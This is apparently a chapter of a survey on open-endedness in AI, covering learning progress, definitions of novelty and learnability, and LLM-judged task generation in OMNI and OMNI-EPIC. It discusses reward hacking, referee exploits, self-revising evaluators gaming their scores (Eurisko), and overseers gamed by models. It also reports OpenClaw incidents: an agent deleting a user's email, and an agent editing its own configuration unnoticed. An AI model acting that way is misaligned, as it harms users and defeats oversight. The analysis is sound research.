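The levels measure complexity in bits, and each corresponds to a running time. A gap of 10 bits without progress gives odds of about one in a thousand. But the result holds only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so it is informative mainly for large gaps.

The proof needs an assumption about which strings are likely. The formula holds if someone types the string at random. It holds approximately if someone types a random program and the string is its output. Further drops are then more likely, by a factor that grows with the room left for compression. If long-running programs are also considered improbable, the chance of another drop is close to zero. Under the first two assumptions, the best candidate for more effort is the one that made progress most recently.

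The proofs involve running times far beyond any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the pattern on small programs. They ran every program up to a certain size in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. About 2.3 billion of these programs were in Brainfuck, the language used for the self-copying programs in the previous section. In all three systems, the longer a string had gone without progress, the less progress it made later.

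This is good evidence about the outputs of very short programs and much weaker evidence about tasks for a robot or a language model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect subjects such as biology and the weather to behave differently, because each discovery there tends to lead to new puzzles. They also doubt that a language model's sense of what people find interesting can replace a measure of progress, since what helps a person learn may not help a machine.

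Open-ended search raises another difficulty for the rule of following recent progress. The rule applies to a fixed string, which can only shrink so far. A search that generates its own tasks has no such limit, so it could always make recent progress on a family of easy near-copies.

### Four tasks and three scores

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. A robot has a camera with 100 pixels, each black or white. Before each attempt at a task, it predicts the image it will see at the end. Novelty is the average number of pixels in which the final image differs from the three most similar earlier ones. Prediction error is the number of pixels the robot now predicts incorrectly. Learning progress is the fall in that number over the past hour.

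The robot has mastered stacking two blocks, so the final image is always the same and the robot predicts every pixel correctly. It can't push a block through a wall, and it has learned that the block stays where it is. Changing the channel on a noisy television fills the camera's view with random pixels, and the robot predicts half of them wrong on average. After the robot has seen 100 such images, the three most similar to a new image still differ from that image in about 39 pixels.

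The last task is to lay a table the robot already knows how to lay, but with the fork slightly farther left. The fork covers two pixels, so moving it changes four. At first the robot predicts the old position and gets all four pixels wrong, but after an hour it gets only one wrong.

| Task | Novelty | Error an hour ago | Prediction error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (mastered) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
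| Pushing a block through a wall (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the channel (random noise) | 39 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Moving the fork (trivial variation) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Novelty and prediction error both score the television far higher than the fork. Learning progress gives the television no reward and rewards only the fork. The fork's new position can yield a total reward of at most four pixels, but the robot can then move the fork again or move a spoon, and ten objects that can each go in ten places allow ten billion arrangements.

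How long this continues depends on how well the robot generalizes. If it learns after a few arrangements that objects stay where its hand leaves them, it will predict the next arrangement correctly, and its learning progress will drop to zero. A robot that needs a little practice for each new position will keep earning reward from new arrangements. Zhang and colleagues found in their OMNI experiments that trivial variations distract agents guided by learning progress alone.

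Easy variations can also crowd out harder tasks. Suppose the robot is learning to tie a knot, and its error on that task has fallen from 30 pixels to 29 in the same hour. The knot scores 1 and the fork scores 3, so the robot practices with the fork. A designer could tell it to ignore progress smaller than two pixels, but that would exclude the knot and keep the fork.

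## A definition of open-endedness by novelty and learnability to an observer

Novelty search and learning progress score one result or one task at a time. Hughes and colleagues instead define open-endedness as a property of the whole sequence of things a system produces, as seen by an observer. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if its products stay both novel and learnable. The observer keeps being surprised, but seeing more of the earlier products always makes the later ones easier to predict.

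They illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never grasp the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien could analyze every design but might find none of them new. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable, so only the student, of the three, would call the system open-ended.

### The formal statement

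A system *S* produces a sequence of artifacts *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃, …, such as images, scientific papers or game strategies. An observer *O* sees the first *t* artifacts and uses them to build a statistical model, *X̂ₜ*, that predicts later ones. The loss *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) measures how badly this model predicts the *T*th artifact. E is the average over any randomness in the system.

The system is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that

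E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*′)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]

If the observer stops watching after artifact *t*, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer predicts even less well. The prediction error does not have to rise at every step, and it can approach a ceiling as long as it never reaches that ceiling.

The system is learnable if, for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[*ℓ*(*t*′, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]

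Here the target stays the same and the history grows from *t* to *t*′ artifacts. Seeing more must always make the prediction better.

This is a strict condition, and people can violate it by forgetting. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, an article on the chain rule may become harder because the reader has forgotten what a derivative is. They suggest a weaker condition, that a longer history is unlikely to make the prediction worse. They also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated world, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

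### Where interestingness comes in

Interestingness enters the formulas only implicitly, through the loss, because the observer decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another lab's papers, who might ignore the choice of font but pay attention to a new method. Two observers with different losses can therefore both be right even when they disagree about whether a system is open-ended.

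The one restriction is that the observer must choose the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's products, make up others that are novel and learnable, and credit the system with them.

People are the most important observers in this account, but the definition allows any observer, including an AI system. The observer watches the system but cannot intervene in it.

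### Four invented systems

The definition is easier to judge with cases simple enough to calculate.

The copier prints the number 7 forever. After one artifact, the observer predicts every later one perfectly, so the error stays at zero. The copier is not novel because the error never rises. Strictly, it is not learnable either, since an error of zero cannot fall.

The noise source rolls a fair die and prints the result. The observer predicts each roll with the average of the rolls so far, and the loss is the squared difference. After *t* rolls, the expected error is 2.92 × (1 + 1/*t*), where 2.92 is the variance of a die roll. The error falls from 5.83 after one roll to 3.21 after ten and 2.95 after a hundred, so the source is learnable. But the error does not depend on *T*, so a roll in the distant future is no harder to predict than the next one, and the source is not novel. Hughes and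 colleagues also classify the noisy television that traps curious agents as learnable but not novel. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it fails on learnability instead, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

The exploiter publishes successive versions of a program that plays a board game. An automatic referee scores each version, and the program uses tricks that exploit the referee's bugs. For example, one trick makes the opponent run out of time, and another makes the referee count a lost piece as a captured one. Each version keeps all the earlier tricks and adds one, so version *T* contains *T* tricks, none of which makes the program better at the game.

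The discoverer also publishes versions of a game-playing program, but version *T* contains *T* sound strategic ideas.

For both programs, let the loss be the number of tricks or ideas in version *T* that the observer fails to predict. An observer who has studied *t* versions expects only those versions' tricks or ideas to reappear, so the loss is *T* − *t*. After five versions, the loss is 5 on version 10 and 45 on version 50, so both programs are novel. After 40 versions, the loss on version 50 is only 10, so both are learnable.

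| System | Expected error on artifact *T* after seeing *t* | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | No | No |
| Noise source | 2.92 × (1 + 1/*t*) | No | Yes |
| Exploiter | *T* − *t* | Yes | Yes |
| Discoverer | *T* − *t* | Yes | Yes |

So the definition excludes copying and noise, but the exploiter passes with exactly the same error as the discoverer. The definition does exclude a system that repeats a single exploit, which is probably the more common failure. An exploiter might also run out of bugs and be open-ended only up to a time limit, but so might a discoverer with a limited supply of ideas.

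A system that only makes slightly altered copies at random can also formally meet the definition. Suppose a system prints a number, then flips a coin and adds or subtracts 1 to get the next. The best prediction of any later number is the last one seen, and the expected squared error is again *T* − *t*. The history helps because each number is close to the one before. Hughes and colleagues rely on the same property to argue that POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, is learnable. They argue that each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to it.

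The paper suggests that an observer might subtract an estimate of pure randomness from the loss. That would exclude the drifting number, because the errors in predicting it all come from coin flips. It might also remove much of the novelty from any search that relies on random mutation, including a good one.

### Can a better loss exclude the exploiter?

The observer chooses the loss, so it could choose one that ignores tricks. For example, it could predict only the rating each version would earn against people under the proper rules. The exploiter's rating never changes, so the observer would soon predict it perfectly, and the exploiter would fail on novelty, as the copier does.

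The discoverer can still pass if, for example, each new idea adds either 10 or 30 rating points with equal probability. An observer who knows the average gain then has an expected squared error of 100 × (*T* − *t*), which meets both conditions. But if every idea added exactly 20 points, the discoverer would fail because the observer could predict the rating perfectly.

The better loss also does not distinguish improvement from decline, because it measures how hard something is to predict. A program that lost 10 or 30 points with each version would produce the same error, 100 × (*T* − *t*), and would count as equally open-ended.

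So a careful choice of loss can exclude this exploiter, but only if the observer already knows which quality matters and can measure it without the referee, in this case by playing games against people. The definition leaves these requirements, which are the hard part of the problem, to whoever chooses the loss.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned Go largely by playing against itself, as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. But other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero. Years of novel and learnable play had left the program with a large weakness, and Hughes and colleagues accept that their two conditions do not guarantee that a system explores its whole domain.

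### Products people can understand

Hughes and colleagues expect open-ended systems to add to the known risks of AI, for example by inventing things with harmful uses or by pursuing the wrong goal while acting in the world. They consider solving these problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

Hughes and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that people can oversee a system only if they understand what its products mean, which gets harder as the products become more complex. Once people can no longer understand them, they lose control of the system. It also stops being open-ended for them, because they can't learn from it. Safety and usefulness therefore both require that people continue to understand what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues suggest better tools for interpreting AI systems, or systems designed to teach the people observing them.

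Because the error is *T* − *t*, someone who has studied every version so far misses only one component of the next, while someone who stopped at version 5 misses one more with each release. Learnability therefore helps oversight only if people keep studying new versions as fast as the system produces them.

Understanding an exploit makes it easier to deal with, because a person who studies the exploiter's versions will notice that the tricks have nothing to do with the game and can repair the referee. But the observer in the definition only watches, so someone with authority over the system has to make the repair. Hughes and colleagues say that directing such a system without ending its open-endedness is an open problem, and they warn that a system set to explore all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules.

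### The reply to optimism

Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition but reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and nobody can certify one as safe once and for all. If a system is novel, an observer with any fixed amount of knowledge will always find some later products harder to predict. One product can pass a safety test and a later, stranger one from the same system can fail it.

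The first step follows from the novelty condition. The conclusion about harm needs further support, because a product can be unpredictable in the features the loss measures and still have predictable effects. For example, a Go player who could not guess AlphaGo's next strategy could still safely predict that it would win. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that alignment with human values cannot be derived from novelty and learnability and requires a separate measure.

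They also answer several reasons for optimism:

- Groups of interacting AI agents may develop cooperation on their own, so open-endedness could lead to stable and beneficial arrangements. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings is not evidence of safety over long periods, and that a group can amplify failures as well as correct them.
- Open-ended search can make other systems more robust by generating varied attacks on them before they are released. They accept this as an important benefit, but argue that the same capacity for discovery can produce failures outside the range that anyone has tested.
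- Safety rules may be unenforceable or so strict that they destroy the benefits. They answer that they want early analysis of the risks, not a general restriction, and that it could prevent both serious failures and overregulation later.

The reply to the first argument seems the strongest, since an exploiter and a referee that never catches it also form a stable arrangement. Their evidence that trouble has already begun is weaker. It comes from reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. In one, the agent lost an instruction to ask first and began deleting a user's email. In another, it set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. In both cases people failed to control a long-running agent, but neither agent was searching for novelty.

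One remedy they list is a complexity budget, which limits how much each product may differ from the last. This would help people keep up, but it would not stop the exploiter, because the exploiter adds only one trick at a time.

### Useful information instead of surprise

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything. The drifting number is an example. They propose a definition based on how much an agent must know to earn its reward.

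They work with bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward without knowing beforehand how good each action is. Let *θ* stand for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the chosen action. The bit-equivalent of a reward level *ρ* is

*B*(*ρ*) = the smallest *I*(*θ*; *A*) that allows an expected reward of at least *ρ*

where *I*(*θ*; *A*), the mutual information, measures how much the choice of action depends on the unknown facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to the time it has spent there.

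This is impossible with only eight actions, because picking one of eight takes at most 3 bits, however long the agent learns. If rewards have no noise, a single try might reveal an action's value to infinitely many decimal places. That counts as infinite information, but nearly all of it is useless for choosing an action.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify. It is in effect an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Only about 16 percent of the switches have positive values, so trying an unknown one usually lowers the total. To earn more, the agent must learn about more switches. An agent that only considers the first 100 can never use more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent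 that gradually considers more of the row, on a suitable schedule, achieves open-ended learning.

Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness as a property of an environment and a reward, while Hughes and colleagues define it for a sequence of products and an observer. Zhu and Van Roy's definition handles noise and aimless drift better, since neither helps an agent earn more reward, but it takes the reward as given. If each switch were a possible exploit of the referee and 16 percent of them raised the score, the mathematics would be the same, and an agent that kept learning more about the referee's bugs would achieve open-ended learning. The theory also covers only bandits so far and has not been extended to environments that change.

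### Evaluators that revise themselves

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) explains why open-ended systems may need to revise their own evaluators, and why that is dangerous. It describes two gaps between current AI and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts instead of recombining old ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value may show only in later use. The concept of entropy, for example, proved useful through later theories and technologies, so no evaluator fixed beforehand could have scored it fairly.

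One proposed test is that a concept should be kept if it saves more bits across the solutions to many tasks than it takes to define, and if it makes some tasks practical to solve that weren't before. For example, a concept that takes 40 bits to define and saves 5 bits on each of 20 tasks has a net saving of 60 bits. This test is more demanding than asking whether something looks new. But if the evaluator decides what counts as a solution, a trick that works on many tasks could also pass.

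Until real results arrive, a system has to rely on what Cao and Yang call surrogate verifiers, estimates that take little compute, such as compression progress. They warn that a system that can revise its evaluators may drift from its original aims or game these estimates. Their example is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It revised its own rules of thumb, including the ones for judging what was worth pursuing, and some rules gamed the criterion used to score them. Cao and Yang conclude that a system must correct its estimates against real outcomes whenever it can, and rely on the outcomes when the two disagree.

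The worry is reasonable, although Eurisko is one old case and their paper reports no experiment. It also fits the rule that an observer must choose the loss in advance, because a system that can change its own loss could adopt one under which whatever it already produces counts as progress. Adding another automated overseer may only move the problem, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that automated defenses against this kind of gaming can game their own objectives or be gamed by the models they oversee.

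### From classifying systems to selecting results

Hughes and colleagues wrote their definition to classify systems, and other researchers have used it that way. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates and argues that the method meets the definition. When the definition is used to classify systems, including the exploiter is not a mistake, just as a definition of growth can include tumors. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) likewise accepts that a system may be novel and learnable without adequately addressing value.

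Hughes and colleagues do, however, go partway from classifying to selecting. They suggest placing a proxy observer inside the system to steer it toward things the real observer outside will find novel and learnable. They leave open whether anyone can optimize for open-endedness directly.

A program couldn't use this definition directly to score candidates, because both conditions apply to the whole future sequence and no single candidate can meet or fail them. It would have to score each candidate on something local, such as how much seeing it improves the observer's predictions of later ones. In the board-game example, each new trick and each new idea would get the same score, since either one removes one error from every later prediction.

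The search would mostly keep whichever of the two takes less time to find. If it finds an exploit every hour and a sound idea every ten hours, and divides its time equally between them, ten of every eleven components it keeps will be exploits. If it directs its effort to whatever yields the most per hour, it will stop looking for sound ideas.

A proxy observer is also no longer an outside check, and the search could exploit it by creating its own puzzles, just as it could exploit a reward for compression progress. Even a separate observer whose judgments never reach the search would have to record how good the results are as well as how surprising they are, because prediction error alone cannot distinguish exploitation from discovery.

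## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: a language model chooses the tasks

A language model can serve as the proxy observer inside an open-ended system. Zhang and colleagues had already built something close to this in OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which trains an agent on many tasks and asks a language model which of them are worth practicing.

Zhang and colleagues start from the problem that formulas for novelty fail once a search optimizes them. They compare interestingness to obscenity, of which Justice Potter Stewart said "I know it when I see it", because people can usually tell whether something is interesting even if they can't define the word. They argue that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing should have absorbed the same sense, so a researcher can ask the model instead of writing a formula.

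This requires the model's judgments to match people's and to keep matching them once a system depends on those judgments. The second requirement is harder to test.

### From success rates to a practice schedule

OMNI's agent learns by reinforcement learning. At regular intervals the system tests the agent on every task and recalculates how often to assign each one:

1. It corrects the success rate for luck. If random play succeeds at rate *r* and the agent at rate *s*, the corrected rate is (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). For example, a task that random play solves 20 percent of the time and the agent solves 60 percent of the time gets 0.5.
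2. It updates two moving averages. The recent average moves a tenth of the way toward the new result. The gradual average then moves a tenth of the way toward the recent one, so it lags behind.
3. It puts both averages through the function *f*(*p*) = 0.9*p*/(0.1 + 0.8*p*) and takes the absolute difference between the results as the learning progress on that task.
4. It converts learning progress into sampling weights, which are highest for the tasks with the most progress.
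5. A model judge divides the tasks into interesting and boring ones, and the system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

The function *f* magnifies differences between low success rates. If the averages are 5 and 10 percent, the learning progress is 0.18, about 28 times what it is when they are 90 and 95 percent. OMNI therefore favors hard tasks that the agent is just beginning to learn.

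The judge's verdict greatly changes how practice is divided among tasks. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed the same progress, the boring ones would take up 86 percent of practice without the judge and 0.6 percent with it.

The language model judges tasks by comparing them with one another. The system first labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and lists it in the prompt as something the agent does well. The model then marks which of the remaining tasks are boring given what the agent already does well. The system adds the most successful unlabeled task to the interesting list and asks again, until every task has a label. For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, that task goes first, and the model should then mark "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring. The recipe search described earlier had no such comparison, which is why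 flatbread recipes could accumulate.

### A test with planted distractions

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They removed the game's survival elements and kept 15 tasks that they counted as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They then added 90 boring tasks that differed from these only in a number, such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 tasks meant to be too hard to learn, and fixed the agent's success rate on them at zero.

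The OMNI paper compared choosing tasks at random, choosing them by learning progress alone, and choosing them with OMNI, which adds the judge to learning progress. In Crafter, the judge was GPT-3. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time.

OMNI repeats the comparison in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Each of the 1,364 tasks was a chain of up to five instructions, and GPT-4 was the judge. The table gives the median results.

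| | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: success rate on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: success rate on all tasks | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

When tasks were chosen at random, agents mostly practiced ones they had no hope of learning. Choosing by learning progress avoided this, but much of the practice then went to repeats. OMNI's agents rarely practiced these boring tasks, yet they learned more of them than agents guided by learning progress alone, presumably because an agent that can reliably find and mine iron can also do it five times.

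The games' rules determine whether the agent has collected wood or reached the ball, so neither the agent nor the judge could inflate the count of learned tasks. The BabyAI gains are small in absolute terms because nearly all the tasks were too hard for any of the agents.

To test the model judge, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an oracle, a hand-written rule that gave what they considered the right answers. The two versions performed nearly equally well, and only one of the comparisons between them, across both games, was statistically significant. Ten runs per method can't prove that the two judges are equally good, but the model judge evidently came close to the oracle.

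### What the judge had to recognize

The oracle's labels reflected the experimenters' own opinion. In Crafter, their 15 tasks were labeled interesting and everything else boring. In BabyAI, single instructions were labeled interesting because the agent should learn those first, which seems closer to a teaching plan than a record of what people find interesting. Gangloff makes the same objection to exploring agents in general, arguing that their designers don't compare interestingness with what people actually select, whether the agents define it relative to themselves or take it from a model.

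GPT-3 also received guidance from its prompts. The Crafter prompt contained three worked examples, each showing that repeats of a known task are boring. In the first, the agent can collect wood, and the answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting but "collect 2 drink" as interesting. The BabyAI prompt similarly described recombinations of known instructions as boring. GPT-3 therefore had to apply a pattern it had just been shown, which is much easier than judging what humans find interesting without such guidance.

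Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge. It used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A clustering program then grouped the descriptions, and once one task in a group counted as interesting, the judge labeled the rest boring. In shorter runs of 30 million steps, this judge handled repeats as well as GPT-3 did. The main Crafter result therefore shows that filtering out near-copies helps, but not that the filter needs to understand what people find interesting.

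A variant with compound tasks is better evidence for the language model. It adds all 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and counts them as boring too. OMNI learned 11 interesting tasks, as did the oracle, while learning progress alone led to 9. OMNI also significantly outperformed the embedding judge. A compound description is longer and looks different from its parts, so a similarity measure can wrongly rate it as new. The standard Crafter examples contain no compound tasks, so GPT-3 presumably had to infer that doing two familiar things in a row teaches little.

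All of these tests concern redundancy. An interesting task must also be worth pursuing, but the Crafter test included no pointless tasks that were clearly different from the rest, such as walking in a circle or building a tower and knocking it down. Every learnable task was either on the approved list or a variation of something on it. A judge could therefore have scored almost perfectly by detecting repetition, without assessing whether tasks were worth pursuing.

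### Synonyms

In another Crafter variant, human judgment was a poor guide to what the agent needed. Zhang and colleagues gave each task five synonyms, so that "collect wood" also appeared as "gather wood" and "harvest wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people probably would. But the agent received the words of each task as arbitrary codes, so it had to learn separately that "gather" and "collect" call for the same action.

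With the synonyms included, OMNI learned 307 tasks of all kinds, almost the same as the 302 for learning progress alone. The oracle version learned 389. The experimenters then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent did not understand synonyms. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as interesting, and OMNI learned 393 tasks.

The paper introduces synonyms as another kind of boring task, but its oracle counts them as interesting, apparently because practicing them helps this agent. In practice, the standard was whether a task helped the learner. A model of human taste met that standard only after someone explained how the learner differed from a person. This fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's doubt about using a language model to judge what people find interesting.

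The correction was easy because the experimenters knew the agent's limitations and had an oracle for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's success rates on synonymous tasks, and both models changed their judgments without being told why the rates differed. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary, but a language model that can learn about the agent from data would depend less on someone noticing its mistakes.

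### Letting the model propose tasks

A fixed list of 1,128 tasks is far from open-ended. In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks. GPT-4 received lists of what the agent could and couldn't do, and proposed three new tasks at a time. For each task, it wrote a sequence of conditions that the system could check. The prompt contained no worked examples, so GPT-4's proposals depended more on its own judgments of what was interesting.

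After a million steps, OMNI's agent had learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60 percent. An agent trained by learning progress on random tasks had learned 2, and one that practiced random tasks without using learning progress had learned none.

The random tasks were often extremely difficult, since they could require up to ten situations in a row. One combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread. GPT-4's proposals included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. The experiment shows that GPT-4 suggests more learnable tasks than a random generator does, but it can't show how much GPT-4's judgments of interestingness contributed.

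It also had GPT-4 decide what counts as success. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, and the conditions it wrote require the agent to see the potato, then see the knife, and then have a sliced potato. They don't require the agent to hold the knife. This gap is harmless here, but an agent can exploit gaps like it.

### OMNI-EPIC writes each task as a program

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that language models write the simulated world as well as the task. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". The system starts with three task descriptions and repeats the following loop:

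1. It picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves similar ones, five that robots have learned and five that they have failed to learn.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these tasks with their code and proposes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes a Python program for a physics simulator. The program creates the objects and defines the reward, the conditions that end an attempt, and a check for success. If it fails to run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five times.
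4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it decides that the task is not interesting, the system discards it.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task for about an hour, starting from the skills that a robot learned on the most similar solved task.
6. If the robot passes the success check, the task joins the archive as learned. Otherwise a model revises it, for example by removing obstacles. If the robot still can't learn it, the task joins the archive as a failure.

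The original OMNI measured learnability from changes in success rates, while OMNI-EPIC has the proposing model estimate it from past successes and failures. OMNI-EPIC judges a task's interestingness after proposing it, because a model can't process an archive of unlimited size and because judging an idea is often easier than producing a good one. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new.

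### Results and their measures

Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming success on every task, to see where the proposals would lead. The starting tasks had no moving objects. Later tasks included levers and moving platforms, and some required the robot to kick a ball past obstacles or clear debris from a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer.

OMNI-EPIC measured variety by converting each task's text and code into numbers, plotting the tasks on a grid, and counting the occupied squares. The full system filled more squares than a version without an archive and a version without interestingness. This is reasonable evidence of variety, though there were only three runs per method. The version without interestingness lacked both the request for interesting tasks in the proposer's prompt and the judge that came afterward, so the comparison can't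 show how much the judge contributed.

OMNI-EPIC then reports five shorter runs with real training. In the run it describes most fully, the judge rejected 1 of 23 proposed tasks, and robots learned 16 of the rest and failed at 6. Either the proposer was very good or the judge let too much through, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

Some of the shorter tests changed the information given to the model that proposes tasks. Robots learned none of its tasks when the prompt no longer mentioned learnability. When the model was no longer shown failed tasks, it kept proposing similar ones, and robots learned only 7. These appear to be single runs, but they suggest that a model asked only for interesting tasks proposes appealing ones that robots cannot learn.

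An existing measure of progress counts the environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues also required a language model to rate the task as interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC outperformed both alternatives on the old and the new measure, and its count kept rising throughout the run.

In OMNI-EPIC's runs, the two measures gave the same count. Faldor and colleagues take this to mean that every task the robots learned was interesting. But a model had already screened those tasks using the same kind of judgment, so a second model's approval adds little independent evidence. The older measure avoids this problem but still depends on success checks that a language model wrote.

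### Do people agree with the success checks?

The paper includes a test in which fifty people watched videos of robots attempting tasks, read the task descriptions, and judged whether each robot had succeeded. They agreed with the automatic checks 72.7 percent of the time. The participants were not asked whether the tasks were interesting.

The 72.7 percent agreement may also be less impressive than it looks. In the run described above, the checks passed the same share of tasks, 16 of the 22 that robots trained on. If the videos had the same mix of passes and failures, a participant who answered "success" every time would have agreed with the checks just as often.

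In the published code, the success check doesn't always match the task description. In the construction-site task, the robot is supposed to pick up 15 pieces of debris and put each one in the correct bin. The program counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece then touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. A robot could therefore succeed by pushing each piece against the side of the right block and returning to its starting point. This task comes from the run without training, so no robot attempted it. In another environment, which rewards the robot for climbing onto a box and jumping onto a wall, any contact with the wall counts as success.

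Faldor and colleagues argue that success checks are less vulnerable to exploitation than rewards because the robot never trains on the checks. A robot that exploits a flaw in the reward function will indeed fail an independent check that tests for the real goal. But the same model writes the reward and the check from the same description, so both can contain the same misunderstanding. In the construction-site program, the success check even uses records that the reward function keeps, so a brick that earns a reward for touching its bin also counts toward success.

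They had hoped to use vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, to judge success from pictures of the robot. Preliminary tests showed that these models were not yet accurate enough. They also acknowledge several other limitations:

- The system can build only what its physics simulator supports, although in principle it could write any environment that a computer can run.
- Each robot learns one task, so the experiments provide no evidence of general ability.
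- The proposer could get stuck alternating between kinds of tasks that the judge keeps rejecting, although they consider this unlikely.
- The models might be reproducing environments from their training data. A search online did not find the same ones, but that cannot settle the matter.

### Intelligent Go-Explore

Go-Explore is an earlier algorithm for games in which rewards are rare. It saves the situations it reaches, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. Its designers had to specify what made a situation promising, such as a new location or an extra key. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4 to choose which saved situation to return to and which actions to try, and to judge whether each new situation is interesting enough to save.

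Ablation experiments tested the parts separately by replacing the model's choices with random ones, or by removing the model judge and saving everything. In a text game about cooking, the full method succeeded in 92 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent without the judge and zero with random actions. In a difficult BabyAI task, the rates were 84, 64 and 24 percent respectively, and the archive grew about eight times as large without the judge. Choosing sensible actions mattered more to success than judging what to save. With margins of error of up to 20 points, the judge's contribution to success is uncertain, but it clearly kept the archive smaller.

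The judge's job is also easier here. Each game has a fixed goal, and the judge is prompted to choose situations that are relevant to that goal or could lead somewhere new. The archive holds real game situations, which the explorer can reach but can't describe in its own favor. The game determines whether the agent has won, which gave Lu and colleagues an outside check on the whole process.

### Later uses of the judge

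*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses the same kind of judge for a new purpose, in a system where one language model writes tests to discover what another can do. The first model reads a sample from an archive of earlier tests, writes a new family of tasks in code, and discards it if it is not "interestingly new" compared with its nearest neighbors in the archive. The second model then attempts the tasks, and the archive records those it consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failure modes. A faulty test could add a capability to the archive that the second model does not have, whereas an uninteresting test only wastes some computing time.

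*SENSEI* (2025) applies a related idea to exploration by simulated robots, with vision-language models as the guide. It includes a comparison with a hand-written oracle, whose supposedly right answers depend on a good deal of judgment. The oracle labels a situation at a robot's desk as interesting if, for example, an object is moving or a drawer is open. But the ball rolls without friction, so its movement counts only when the robot's arm is nearby. Otherwise, a robot could push the ball once and collect interesting situations for as long as the ball kept rolling. The rules also cover essentially the same tasks that the environment's designers had defined, so this oracle, like the one for OMNI, reflects what somebody had already decided the robot should learn.

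Gangloff cites several studies that compare human and model judgments of interestingness, in addition to his own work on theorems. They address whether the model agrees with anyone besides the experimenters, a question that OMNI's oracle left open.

### Pressure on the judge

In OMNI's Crafter and BabyAI experiments, the agent earned reward for completing tasks, not for satisfying the judge, whose verdict only affected which tasks the agent practiced. The judge read task names that the experimenters had written in advance. The agent could influence the order in which tasks came up, because the system sorted them by success rate, but it couldn't rename a task such as "collect 7 wood" to make it seem more interesting. These experiments show that a language model can filter repetition from a list that nobody has designed to deceive it.

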